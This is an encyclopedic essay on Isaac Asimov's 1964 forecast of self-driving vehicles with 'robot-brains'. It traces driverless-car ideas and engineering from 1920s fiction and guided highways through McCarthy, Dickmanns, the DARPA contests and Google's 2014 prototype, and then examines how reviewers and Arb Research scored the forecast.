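# Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecast of vehicles with "robot-brains"

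## What Asimov wrote in 1964 and where the idea came from

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) was an American biochemist and science fiction writer, best known for his stories about robots. On 16 August 1964 the New York Times published his essay *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, in which he guessed what life would be like fifty years later. He expected that much effort would go into designing road vehicles with "robot-brains" that would drive themselves to a chosen destination.

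The occasion was the 1964 New York World's Fair, an exhibition in Queens where companies showed their products and their visions of the future. It opened on 22 April, and the newspaper sent Asimov there that summer, according to NPR's *The Wonders Of The Year 2014, As Told By Isaac Asimov* (2014). The most popular exhibit was General Motors' ride, Futurama. *General Motors Futurama Exhibit at the New York World's Fair, 1964-1965*, from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, puts its attendance at more than 26 million. Asimov wrote about this exhibit and those of General Electric and IBM. He then asked what a fair in 2014 would show, and began his answer, "I don't know, but I can guess."

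### The two sentences on robot-brains

Asimov devoted two sentences to self-driving vehicles. In the first, he wrote, "Much effort will be put into the designing of vehicles with 'Robot-brains'", which could be set "for particular destinations" and would go there "without interference by the slow reflexes of a human driver". In the second, he suspected that a major attraction of the 2014 fair would be rides on "small roboticized cars", which would move about in crowds "at the two-foot level" and automatically avoid each other.

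There are four claims here, and they need not stand or fall together.

- (a) By 2014 much effort goes into designing such vehicles. This is true if companies or laboratories were by then spending serious money and engineering time on them, and false if everyone had dropped the idea or left it to a few hobbyists. "Much" has no threshold, so a middling level of effort would leave the matter open.
- (b) The designers' goal is a vehicle that takes a destination and drives itself there. This is false if all the effort went into something else, for example cars that hold their lane while a human stays in charge. It does not require that anyone had finished such a vehicle.
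- (c) The reason for leaving the human out is the driver's "slow reflexes". For this to hold, a machine must react to events on the road faster than a person does, and the human delay must matter. Drink, distraction and bad judgment do not come into it.
- (d) Visitors to a 2014 fair ride in small automatic cars that avoid each other "at the two-foot level". This needs working cars, a public ride and, on a literal reading, a fair.

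Asimov attached no probability to any of this and gave no date by which the public would be using the vehicles. His sentence doesn't date the design effort either; that date comes from the essay's 2014 setting. The vagueness seems deliberate, since he was definite elsewhere in the essay. Electroluminescent panels would "be in common use" by 2014, and fission plants would supply well over half of humanity's power. He predicted only that certain other things would exist, such as robots and an experimental fusion plant or two. A manned expedition to Mars would only be "in the works". Vehicles with robot-brains belong with the Mars expedition, among the things people would be working on.

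Asimov also forecast fairground rides in cars that steered around each other, which implies that somebody would have built cars that worked, at least in an enclosed space without ordinary traffic. He hedged this claim with "I suspect", unlike his claim about the design effort. He therefore forecast a large engineering effort and, less firmly, a public demonstration, but not vehicles in service.

### Air jets, clumsy robots and routine jobs

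The small cars "at the two-foot level" in claim (d) are hovering cars, which Asimov described in the preceding paragraphs. He thought it very likely that highways, at least in the richer parts of the world, would "have passed their peak" by 2014, because travel would increasingly leave the ground. Jets of compressed air would hold cars a foot or two up, so they could travel over lawns as well as pavement. They could also cross water, though local ordinances would discourage this. A ride in a driverless car on wheels would therefore satisfy claim (d) only in part. The sentence about design effort is about "vehicles" in general and does not depend on the air jets.

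Earlier in the essay, Asimov describes seeing computers translate Russian into English at the IBM exhibit. He expected such computers, "much miniaturized", to serve as the brains of robots, so a "robot-brain" in a vehicle is a small computer that controls it. He thought robots themselves would be "neither common nor very good" in 2014. His example was a robot housemaid, "large, clumsy" and slow, that IBM might exhibit, with fairgoers scattering rubbish to watch it clean up.

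Near the end, however, he predicted that the world of 2014 would have "few routine jobs" that some machine could not do better than any human being. Driving a truck or a taxi looks like a routine job. If it is, Asimov seems to have expected some machine to drive better than any human by 2014, a much bolder claim than the one in his passage on vehicles.

The inference has gaps. The word "few" allows exceptions, and driving could be one of them. He also never stated whether he counted driving as routine. Housework is stronger evidence that driving in traffic could be an exception, because it is about as routine as work gets, yet the best machine he imagined doing it in 2014 was a slow, clumsy showpiece. The remark about "slow reflexes" doesn't settle the matter either, because a machine that reacts faster than a person may still drive worse. Strictly, then, he did not commit himself to machines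 that drive better than people by 2014. The two parts of the essay are hard to reconcile, and a critic may fairly count the sentence about jobs against him, but as a separate forecast about jobs.

### Driverless cars in fiction before 1964

The driverless car was first shown to the public more than forty years before 1964. Kröger's cultural history of automated driving, *Das automatisierte Fahren im gesellschaftsgeschichtlichen und kulturwissenschaftlichen Kontext* (2015), dates that showing to 5 August 1921, at a military airfield in Dayton, Ohio. A person in an army truck following thirty metres behind steered the small car by radio.

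Novelists soon imagined cars that did without the second vehicle. In Werner Illing's German novel *Utopolis* (1930), a metal plate etched with a map of the city replaces the steering wheel, and the car drives off when the rider moves a pointer across the map. The car depends on signals exchanged between a prism at its front and lights in the walls of the houses, which regulate its speed and steering. David H. Keller's story "The Living Machine" (1935) has a car that obeys spoken directions. It reduces accidents and lets old and blind people use a car, until the machines run wild and start hunting pedestrians. The Computer History Museum's *Where to Next?* describes Keller's story as the first about self-driving that its staff could find, but Illing's novel, which Kröger discusses, is five years older.

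Asimov had already used the idea of cars with robot brains in "Sally", a 1953 story that he later included in *The Complete Robot*. The narrator, a former chauffeur named Jake, looks after a farm for retired cars. The cars have positronic brains, the fictional devices that also run the robots in Asimov's other stories, and by the time of the story the law allows no other kind of car on the highways. Two parts of the 1964 passage already appear in the story. Jake says you "punched your destination" and let the car go its own way, and a positronic brain "can react much faster than a human one".

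Jake gives another reason, which Asimov left out of the essay. Cars driven by humans used to kill tens of thousands of people every year, and the automatics ended those deaths. "Sally" also describes in more detail how people would use the cars. Few can afford one, so most call a company, and a shared automatic bus stops at the door within minutes. Jake's rich employer buys one of the early models and keeps Jake behind the wheel "in case anything goes wrong".

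The oldest car on the farm is a '15 model, "one of the original automatics". Since Sally is a 2045 convertible, '15 must mean 2015. That date fits fairly well with the 1964 essay, in which people in 2014 are putting much effort into designing vehicles with "robot-brains", though a date in a story shouldn't be treated as a prediction.

### Cables, towers and the Firebird cars

The novelists imagined cars that could think, while engineers mostly worked on the automated highway, a road with cables, magnets or radio equipment that guides the cars on it. General Motors gave the idea major publicity with the first Futurama, its exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair. Visitors sat in 552 moving chairs and looked down on a model of America as it might look in 1960, with express lanes for 50, 75 and 100 miles an hour.

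It is not entirely clear how automatic these highways were meant to be. In the narration, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Don't Blame the Future* (2023) reproduces, experts in control towers would "advise drivers by radio control signals" when to change lanes, so a driver would still be at the wheel. Norman Bel Geddes, who designed the exhibit, went further in *Magic Motorways* (1940), proposing that a radio beam or an electrical conductor in the road surface should control the car directly. He argued that the human driver had not improved in thirty years. The driver saw no better, "he reacts no faster", he thought no better, and he was as drunk and absent-minded as ever. Asimov's "slow reflexes" is one of these faults.

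The electronics company RCA built a version of the road with a conductor in it, starting in 1953 with a miniature car that followed wires on a laboratory floor. On 10 October 1957, RCA and the State of Nebraska demonstrated a full-size system on 400 feet of public highway outside Lincoln. Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future* (2017) contains RCA's own account of the test, from January 1958.

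To keep cars apart, the builders had laid rectangular loops of wire, six feet by twenty, under the lane at intervals slightly longer than a car. A car passing over a loop changed the current in it. A roadside circuit detected the change, lit a warning lamp and switched on an antenna under the road behind the car, which sent a radio signal that a following car with the right receiver could pick up. For steering, a cable under the middle of the lane carried a separate signal, which the test car received through an antenna at each end of its front bumper. Both antennas received the signal at the same strength while the car was centred, but when it drifted, one signal grew stronger and the other weaker, which showed the direction of the drift.

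In Nebraska this difference only moved a needle on a meter, and buzzers and lights were used instead of automatic brakes. The Henry Ford's *"Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway," 1957-1958* says the system guided a car "without input from a driver", which therefore overstates the Nebraska demonstration, at least by RCA's own description. General Motors automated the steering a few months later. On 14 February 1958, as Kröger recounts, a Chevrolet with two electronic sensors at the front followed a cable along a one-mile test track in Warren, Michigan, and the system turned the steering wheel. The equipment worked, but The Henry Ford judges RCA's system too expensive for practical use.

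General Motors also presented the idea through its Firebird show cars. *GM Theater* (2025), by General Motors, describes the musical film the company made for the Firebird II of 1956. In the film, a family stuck in traffic imagines itself in 1976. A man in a control tower gives permission to enter the electronic control strip, and the father lets go of the wheel, which slides into the dashboard. Kröger notes that the technology did not yet work. The Firebird III of 1958 replaced the wheel with a stick and kept the cable. General Motors showed it at the Seattle World's Fair of 1962. The company's advertisement in the souvenir programme, transcribed in Gizmodo's *GM Car of the Future (1962)*, promised both "automatic highways" and vehicles that "float along on a pad of air". Asimov put the same two ideas side by side in 1964.

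The Firebird IV was on display at the fair Asimov visited. According to Car Design News' *Concept Car of the Week*, a punch card was meant to tell an on-board computer where to take the car, and transponders along the highway would help it navigate. None of this worked. The Henry Ford's *General Motors Firebird IV Concept Model, 1964* states that the car was purely for show and had no powertrain. Asimov did not mention the car in his essay, so we can only guess whether he had it in mind.

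Others were working on smaller vehicles. On 4 July 1964, six weeks before the essay came out, *Science News Letter* reported on the Commucar, a light electric car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to an excerpt in Science News' *Self-driving cars are not a thing of the past*, the owner could drive and park it on any road, but on special 60-mile-an-hour arteries an arm on the car's side would connect to a rail that supplied power and steering. The same year, the transport planner Donn Fichter published *Individualized Automatic Transit and the City*, a plan for small automatic cars that would carry people around a city on dedicated guideways.

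### Was any of it new?

Matt Novak, who writes about past visions of the future, argues that Asimov's predictions were not new. In Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964*, he writes that popular futurism of the 1950s and early 1960s had already promised everything in the essay, and that nearly all of it appears in *The Jetsons*, a cartoon series of 1962–63. He does not mean this as a criticism of Asimov; he thinks visions of the future develop slowly, with contributions from many people. As earlier examples of driverless cars, he cites the 1939 Futurama exhibit and a 1950s advertisement in which a family plays a board game while the car drives itself.

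Novak somewhat overstates what Futurama showed, since its narration mentions drivers, but the case has more support than his two examples. By 1964, cars that take a destination had already appeared in Illing, in "Sally", and on television in Disney's *Magic Highway U.S.A.* (1958), where a father enters the destination on a console and holds a business meeting on the way. The complaint about human reactions went back at least to Bel Geddes's book, and the hovering vehicles came from General Motors.

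In Asimov's defense, he put the brain in the vehicle, whereas most engineering schemes put the guidance in the road. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who would soon propose an "automatic chauffeur" for ordinary roads, wrote in *Computer Controlled Cars* that most of his predecessors had relied on simple mechanisms that sense a buried cable. Weber (2014), in *Where to?*, a history of autonomous vehicles, calls the early plans "more railroads than robots". The Federal Highway Administration's historian found that as late as 1969, the experts quoted in a National Geographic article still thought of the computer as something outside the car. Asimov's vehicles also used air jets to float over lawns and across water, where they could not follow a cable under a highway.

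The on-board computer and the preset destination were not new in 1964, even among engineers. RCA's 1958 article ends with the prospect that cars would change routes according to a program "pre-set on an electronic computer in the vehicle", and the Firebird IV was to have a punch card. These designs still relied on the road for steering, or at least for the signals that steering depended on, and RCA's driver had to take over on leaving the high-speed road. A car that needed no help from the road would have been new to engineers, but Asimov never quite promised one. He wrote nothing about how a robot-brain would perceive its surroundings. Its independence from the road is an inference from the air jets, and perhaps from "Sally", where the car "scans the road" for itself.

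The idea appeared in fiction first, and Novak's thesis is about popular futurism, which includes fiction. On this point, Asimov deserves credit at most for siding with fiction writers, himself included, against the engineers of his day.

He was more unusual in how little he promised. General Motors had set its express highways in 1960 and its singing family in 1976. Asimov expected that in 2014 people would still be hard at work on the design. Novak credits the essay's successes to this habit of toning down the enthusiasm of the time. It was good judgment, but it also made the forecast much easier to satisfy. General Motors already had a car that steered itself along a cable in 1958, and claim (a) required only that somebody be working hard on the problem in 2014.

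## From guided roads to Google's prototype, 1964 to 2014

Between 1964 and 2014, engineers moved the equipment for automatic driving out of the road and into the car. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made an early argument for this in *Computer Controlled Cars*. The essay is undated, but a copy among the laboratory's old computer files is dated 17 August 1971, McCarthy's 1986 revision mentions "the 1970 version", and others have dated it to 1969. He therefore wrote it five to seven years after Asimov's forecast. Most people still expected equipment in the road to control cars. In April 1968 the trade newspaper Computerworld ran a story headed "A Driverless Car In Your Future", which, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *April 3, 1968*, was about computer-controlled roads.

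### McCarthy's automatic chauffeur

In McCarthy's automatic chauffeur, the user types a destination on a keyboard, and a computer in the car drives there on existing roads, using television cameras that give it the same view a human driver has. Passengers don't need to know how to drive. The car can also travel empty, so it could take a husband to work and return home for his wife to use.

McCarthy thought buried cables would achieve too little, since they would only let people use the freeways "a bit more efficiently". They also can't detect dogs, children, potholes or objects that have fallen off trucks, so the road's owner would have to keep the road clear of them, which might be impossible. His own system would be useful to the first person who bought it, even if nobody else did. This is probably his best argument, because guided cars are useless until somebody has paid to rebuild the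 roads.

At the prices of the time, a computer able to control a car would cost $400,000 to $800,000 and fill a large van. McCarthy expected ten years of progress to cut the cost to a tenth and mass production to cut it to a third of that, or roughly $13,000 to $27,000. He called these figures guesses, but they were reasonable. In his 1986 revision, the computer cost $20,000 to $50,000 before any savings from mass production. His estimate for developing the whole system rose from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

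He thought the public would probably accept the system only if it cut road deaths five-fold, to about 10,000 a year in the United States. He estimated that showing it was that safe would take about 25,000 automobile-years of testing. He gave no derivation, but the estimate can be checked against the death rate at the time. Around 1970 the country had some 110 million vehicles and a little over 50,000 road deaths a year, or one death per 2,100 vehicle-years. At that rate, 25,000 vehicle-years would bring about twelve deaths with human drivers, and two or three with a system five times safer. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the test could show that the computer was safer than people, but two or three deaths are too few to establish the factor of five with any precision.

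McCarthy worried more about the programs than the hardware. The programs would have to recognise people, animals, traffic police, shadows, pieces of paper and cardboard boxes, and he called visual pattern recognition the "most intricate single problem". He was sure that a machine could eventually handle emergencies better than people because its attention would not lapse and it could look behind the car every second, but he did not list reaction time, which was Asimov's reason.

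McCarthy believed that a computer about as powerful as the PDP-10, a large machine of the period, would be enough, but his laboratory's experiments suggest otherwise. *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012) describes a small electric vehicle with a television camera and a radio link to the laboratory's computer. By 1971 Rodney Schmidt had got it to follow a white line at 0.8 miles an hour in controlled lighting. In 1979, with a processor about four times as fast, Hans Moravec's program drove the cart across a room full of chairs in about five hours. The cart moved one metre at a time, then stopped for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer calculated the next move.

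### Cars that steered by camera

Ernst Dickmanns, of the German armed forces' university in Munich, reached highway speed by greatly reducing the computing needed for each image. His program kept a model of the road, the nearby vehicles and their motion, and predicted where their edges should appear in the next image. It looked for the edges there and used any error to correct the model, so it didn't need to store earlier images. In 1987 his five-ton van drove itself at 96 km/h, its top speed, on an empty stretch of new autobahn. *Evolution of the “4-D Approach” to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles* (Dickmanns, 2024) recounts that PROMETHEUS, a European research programme, then switched from buried cables to cameras for steering.

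According to Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, the carmakers' senior managers accepted autonomous driving by camera as an official goal of PROMETHEUS only in 1991. In 1994, two Mercedes sedans with up to sixty processors drove themselves in ordinary three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h. They followed other cars, and they changed lanes only after the safety driver had agreed by switching on the indicator. They needed good light because the program found other vehicles mainly by the dark patch underneath them.

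In November 1995 one of these cars drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It drove itself for more than 1,600 km, about 95% of the distance it attempted. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, from the project's website, gives the longest unaided stretch as about 160 km and the top speed as 180 km/h, at which the safety driver had to look out for distant obstacles. The car could not handle construction sites. German road crews mark temporary lanes there in yellow, which overrides the white markings, and the car's black-and-white cameras could not tell the two apart.

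At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Dean Pomerleau had the computer learn to steer from examples. His program ALVINN was a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections that training strengthens or weakens. It took in a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image, processed them through 29 intermediate units, and produced one of 45 steering directions. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. It then steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The training took half an hour, whereas his colleagues had spent months programming a conventional system that drove about as well and twice as fast. At a fork, however, ALVINN could waver between the two roads, and it had no map, so it could not head for a destination.

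Carnegie Mellon's later vehicle Navlab 5, a minivan, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in July 1995. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The program, written by Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, turned the camera image into a view from above and looked for the curve that best fitted lane markings, ruts and road edges. Unmarked fresh asphalt, low sun and shadows forced the researchers to take the wheel. Comparing Navlab 5's 98% with the German car's 95% is unfair to Dickmanns, because his car also controlled its own speed. The researchers worked Navlab 5's throttle and brake themselves, as Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes.

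### The automated highway's last large trial

Meanwhile, the US government was still paying for research on guided roads. A 1991 law required the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, with a road or test track in operation by 1997. Smithsonian magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* gives the budget as $650 million, but that sum covered all research on "intelligent" transport. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) puts the automated highway's share of the department's funding for such research at about 10%.

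In August 1997 a consortium of companies, universities and the California transport department demonstrated 26 vehicles on 12 km of Interstate 15 near San Diego. The Federal Highway Administration's *Research & Technology Transporter* (1997) reported nearly 20,000 km of successful driving. Two of the teams took opposite views on where to put the intelligence.

The University of California at Berkeley ran eight Buicks in a line, 6.5 metres apart. Magnets in the road every 1.4 metres guided the steering, radar measured the gaps, and the leading car reported its movements to the others by radio fifty times a second. Carnegie Mellon's cars and buses used cameras and radar and needed no magnets. One of its cars detected a construction barrel in its lane, steered around it and warned the vehicles behind. Berkeley's design instead relied on barriers and inspections to keep obstacles off the road,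 the requirement McCarthy had thought unrealistic.

*Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) explains that Berkeley locked the human out of the controls because "the slow reflexes of a person" would be dangerous at such short distances. Asimov used almost the same phrase, but here it supports a guided road. The paper's broader reason for automation in general was that drivers were at least partly to blame in 90% of accidents.

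The Department of Transportation withdrew its funding soon afterwards, preferring devices it could get into cars more quickly, such as collision warnings. The Transportation Research Board's committee agreed with the decision. It thought seven years was far too short to settle on a national design, given the technical and social problems, and it objected that the consortium had to both promote automated highways and judge them impartially. The technology had worked when it was demonstrated, but a dedicated lane requires governments, road builders and carmakers to commit together, while Carnegie Mellon's cars could join ordinary traffic one at a time.

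### The DARPA contests

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross the Mojave Desert fastest with nobody aboard and no guidance from the road. No vehicle finished the 142-mile course. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, covering a little over seven miles.

In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in just under seven hours, with two Carnegie Mellon vehicles close behind. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, eleven vehicles had to drive about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, obeying California's traffic rules among each other and cars with human drivers. Six finished, with Carnegie Mellon's Boss first and Stanford's entry second.

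Weber attributes the progress to better software, better radar and laser sensors, and good maps. Most of the successful Urban Challenge teams used a spinning laser scanner made by Velodyne, which had previously made loudspeakers. The scanner measures distances in all directions and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. This lets the computer avoid part of McCarthy's hardest problem, because it no longer has to infer the shape of everything from a flat image.

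### Google's project and the prototype of 2014

Google hired many of the competitors. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team, was already working there on Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. In 2008 he encouraged his colleague Anthony Levandowski to build a self-driving Toyota Prius that could fetch a pizza. The car crossed the San Francisco Bay Bridge in a controlled trial. Google started its own project in 2009 and set the engineers targets such as driving 100,000 miles on public roads and descending San Francisco's winding Lombard Street. According to Weber, its converted Toyota and Lexus cars had driven more than half a million miles by May 2014 without causing an accident.

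At 10,000 miles a year, half a million miles is 50 automobile-years, or one five-hundredth of the testing McCarthy had asked for. Google's cars also had safety drivers ready to take over.

In late May 2014 Google showed a car of its own design, a two-seater without a steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google's *Just press go* promised that such cars would "take you where you want to go at the push of a button". Google capped their speed at 25 miles an hour and planned to build about a hundred. Safety drivers would start testing early versions with manual controls that summer, and a small pilot programme in California might follow within a couple of years.

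The car that Google showed in May could not have gone on the road. *Google's self-driving car takes a big step forward* (Snyder, 2014) reports that in December the company admitted the car had been a mock-up without real headlights and presented the first complete build. The prototypes were not due to leave the test track until the summer of 2015, according to *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (Urmson, 2015).

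### One trip, step by step

ITS International's *Google unveils driverless car* (2014) describes a car in which the passenger enters a destination and pushes a button, and a screen shows the route.

The car first has to work out where it is. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by several metres, which is too much for choosing a lane. So the computer compares what the laser scanner detects, such as kerbs and lamp posts, with a detailed map that Google's staff prepared in advance, and takes the position that gives the best match as the car's location.

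The map also makes it easier to find other road users, since an object that is in the laser picture but not on the map can probably move. Google's sensors could detect objects more than two football fields away in every direction. Its 2014 software could follow hundreds of them at once, including pedestrians and cyclists, according to Automotive IQ's *Google Launch Prototype Self-Driving Car*. The computer uses each one's position, speed and type to estimate where it will be over the next few seconds.

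When a cyclist ahead comes up behind a parked van, the computer predicts that he will swing out into the lane, plans a path and speed that leave him room, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. It repeats this many times a second, so the car can soon speed up again if the cyclist stops instead.

In 2014 the prototype still could not drive where Google had no detailed map. The team had not yet tested its cars in snow and kept them out of heavy rain. With a top speed of 25 miles an hour, the prototype was too slow for freeways, where Dickmanns's Mercedes had driven more than three times as fast twenty years earlier. Google had also not yet shown that any of its cars could drive in ordinary traffic without a safety driver.

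### How much effort there was in 2014

Google's spending alone is good evidence for claim (a), that much effort would be going into the design of such vehicles. In a later lawsuit, a financial analyst at Waymo, the company that the project became, put the project's spending from 2009 to 2015 at $1.1 billion. That is a little under $200 million in 1970 prices, close to the lower end of McCarthy's first estimate, "hundreds of millions".

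Weber writes that Toyota and Nissan were pursuing much the same aim as Google. Nissan's test car, the first that Japan allowed on its roads, had already carried the prime minister. Three American states permitted self-driving cars by May 2014. In September, California issued its first testing permits under new rules, to Google, Audi and Mercedes-Benz. In July 2015, Carnegie Mellon University wrote that virtually every carmaker was working on autonomous vehicles.

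A few driverless vehicles were on sale or in service in places without ordinary traffic. The French company Induct sold the Navia, a $250,000 shuttle that drove around closed sites such as resorts at up to 12 miles an hour. Automatic pods carried passengers between a terminal and a car park at Heathrow airport, and driverless trucks hauled ore in Australian mines.

Some of this work had a different goal from the one Asimov described. BMW and Volvo were selling cars that could keep their lane or brake in an emergency while a human stayed in charge, and Alan Hall of Ford told Weber's readers that in the company's view of the future "the driver remains in control of the vehicle". The industry's total spending on automation would therefore overstate the effort that went into cars that could drive themselves to a given destination, although Google's share was plainly for that purpose.

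## How the forecast was scored

Reviewers began grading Asimov's essay in 2013, and they disagreed about the self-driving vehicles, mainly because they interpreted his forecast differently. Google was testing self-driving cars at the time, but the public could not buy or hail one, and few reviewers disputed this.

### The verdicts of 2013 and 2014

Some of the disagreement came from a shortened quotation. In August 2013 the culture and education website Open Culture published a widely shared list of Asimov's forecasts. The list omitted the words "Much effort will be put into the designing of" and started the quotation at "vehicles with 'Robot-brains'". The shortened version loses claim (a), about effort, and turns claim (b), about what the designers would be trying to build, into a forecast that the vehicles would exist.

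The following month Econlib, an economics website, went through the list and commented on this item, "Still waiting for Google's self-driving car." That is a fair response to the shortened sentence, which is not what Asimov wrote.

The missing words can't be the whole explanation, though. On 3 January 2014, The Millions complained in *Prophet Asimov* that "we still don't have self-driving cars". The item quoted *What the world of 2014 looks like, according to Isaac Asimov*, a Scientific American blog post by the engineer David Wogan that reproduces Asimov's sentence in full. A reader replied the next day that such cars existed and were operating, even if they weren't common.

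The shortened sentence did not always get a bad grade. Digital Trends' *10 predictions that Isaac Asimov got right 50 years ago* counted it as a success because cars could park themselves and supposedly drove themselves around photographing every road on Earth. The second reason is wrong, since people drove Google's Street View cars.

Reviewers who kept the words about effort judged the forecast more favorably. In April, on the fair's fiftieth anniversary, BBC's *World's Fair* (2014) quoted only the part about "much effort" and matched it to Google's car, which is reasonable evidence for claim (a). Vincent (2014), in *Sci-fi writer Isaac Asimov predicted the world of 2014 in 1964*, included the full sentence in an article about what Asimov got wrong. He wrote that driverless cars were not yet in widespread use but were on their way, and that most major manufacturers had their own projects.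 He treated this as a partial success, but if most major manufacturers were working on such cars, claim (a) was true.

In Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* (2014), David Pogue was even more generous, crediting Asimov with "anticipating self-driving cars". A writer can anticipate something just by describing it in advance, so by this standard it matters little whether the effort was made or a car was finished. Pogue also credited him with the "widespread use of nuclear power". Asimov had expected fission to supply well over half of humanity's power, but in 2014 it supplied about a tenth of the world's electricity.

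Asimov's first sentence, as worded, was right about both the effort and its aim, given Google's spending and the car it was trying to build. Econlib and The Millions were right that the public still had no such cars, but Asimov had not forecast that it would. None of these reviewers graded his second sentence, about rides at the fair. Read literally, it was wrong, because there was no such fair in 2014.

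### The Arb study

Reviewers who choose a dozen sentences from one essay tend to choose the striking ones, so they can't show whether its author was good at forecasting. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a more systematic count. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and people often replied by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. He commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

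In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate forecasts. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for forecasts with software and by hand. It left out fiction, so "Sally", Asimov's short story about self-driving cars, did not affect his score.

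Arb and its contractors gave each forecast two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. They also recorded whether the forecast concerned technology alone or its interaction with the economy or culture. They rated difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant something already generally known, 3 meant speculation that followed a trend, and 5 meant a prescient forecast with no trend to go on. Most forecasts had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated forecasts.

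The counts below are Karnofsky's, for forecasts that looked at least thirty years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Asimov's forecasts | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Rate if ambiguous ones count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Difficult, technology only, with a definite date | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% | 50% |

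The hit rate is the number of correct forecasts divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. For technology, that is 11 / (11 + 4), or 73%. If the eight ambiguous forecasts count as misses, the rate falls to 11 / 23, or 48%. The strictest set is too small to support a firm conclusion, because if Arb changed one of the five correct forecasts to incorrect, the hit rate would fall from 83% to 67%.

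Subtracting the technology row from the first row leaves 12 correct and 25 incorrect forecasts about how technology would interact with the economy or culture, or 32% correct. Asimov was much better at predicting machines' abilities than how people would use them. Claim (a) falls between these two categories because it concerns how much work people would put into a machine.

Arb's own report gives Asimov a "strict tech accuracy" of 57%, well below Karnofsky's 73%, mainly because the two treat ambiguous forecasts differently. In Arb's file on Clarke, the strict measure gives an ambiguous forecast no credit but keeps it in the total, whereas Karnofsky removes it from the total. The two figures must also rest on somewhat different sets of forecasts or scores, because the strict method applied to Karnofsky's counts gives 48%. Karnofsky ignored the few forecasts for less than thirty years ahead,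 and Arb kept correcting its data.

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein to be not great but not terrible. Karnofsky called Asimov "quite impressive", although Clarke's overall hit rate was slightly higher than Asimov's, at 47%. Heinlein's was 32%. Karnofsky preferred Asimov because his correct forecasts seemed more detailed and less obvious, so the praise depends on how difficult Karnofsky judged the forecasts to be as well as on the hit rate.

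### How Arb might have scored the robot-brain sentence

Karnofsky doesn't report Arb's score for the robot-brain sentence, so it can't be counted as a hit or a miss. The scores he does report give some idea of Arb's standards. Asimov predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 and that a manned expedition would be "in the works", and Arb rated this forecast as both correct and difficult. Like the sentence on vehicles, it partly concerns work in progress. Digital Trends thought the Mars forecast had come true because Mars One, a private project, had just picked 1,058 finalists for a 2025 mission, which never flew.

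Arb's file on Clarke also shows that a few examples could be enough for Arb to score a prediction as correct. Clarke wrote in 1986 that by 2019 more and more descendants of factory robots would work in other jobs, including as crime fighters. Arb scored the prediction about crime fighters as correct, citing articles about a bomb-carrying police robot in Dallas and robotic police dogs. By that standard, Google's test cars might have satisfied even the shortened version of Asimov's sentence.

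The hit rate also depends on how many forecasts a grader counts in each sentence. In the same entry, Arb split Clarke's sentence into several forecasts by occupation, grading undersea explorers, construction workers, nuclear plant inspectors and crime fighters as correct and "cybernetic companions" as incorrect. Asimov's sentence could likewise count as one forecast or three.

### Could a forecast of "much effort" fail?

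A critic could fairly say that Asimov forecast very little, because engineers were already working on automatic driving in 1964 and he didn't specify what would count as "much."

But forecasts of this kind can fail. Asimov also expected "increasing emphasis" on transport that hardly touched the ground, which Arb marked incorrect. Interest in self-driving cars could have faded too, particularly after the US government stopped paying for the automated highway. So Asimov deserves some credit, though much less than if he had predicted that a single company would spend over $100 million a year on such a car.

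Arb's points don't reflect this difference, because a vague forecast can earn as many as a precise one. Clarke wrote that people should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for military robots. The grader noted that this was "almost too vague to mean anything" but still scored it as correct. Clarke's remark that television would remain the greatest source of lowest-common-denominator programming got one point, with a note that it was "essentially unfalsifiable". The difficulty rating doesn't correct for vagueness, since it measures how surprising a forecast was and not how many outcomes would satisfy it.

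Arb's data collector has conceded that most entries are very different from modern forecasting questions, which specify in advance what would settle them. Anyone scoring Asimov's phrase "much effort" has to choose a threshold after the outcome is known.

### Missing probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things he calls 70% likely come true. Nobody can check this for Asimov, because he gave no probabilities.

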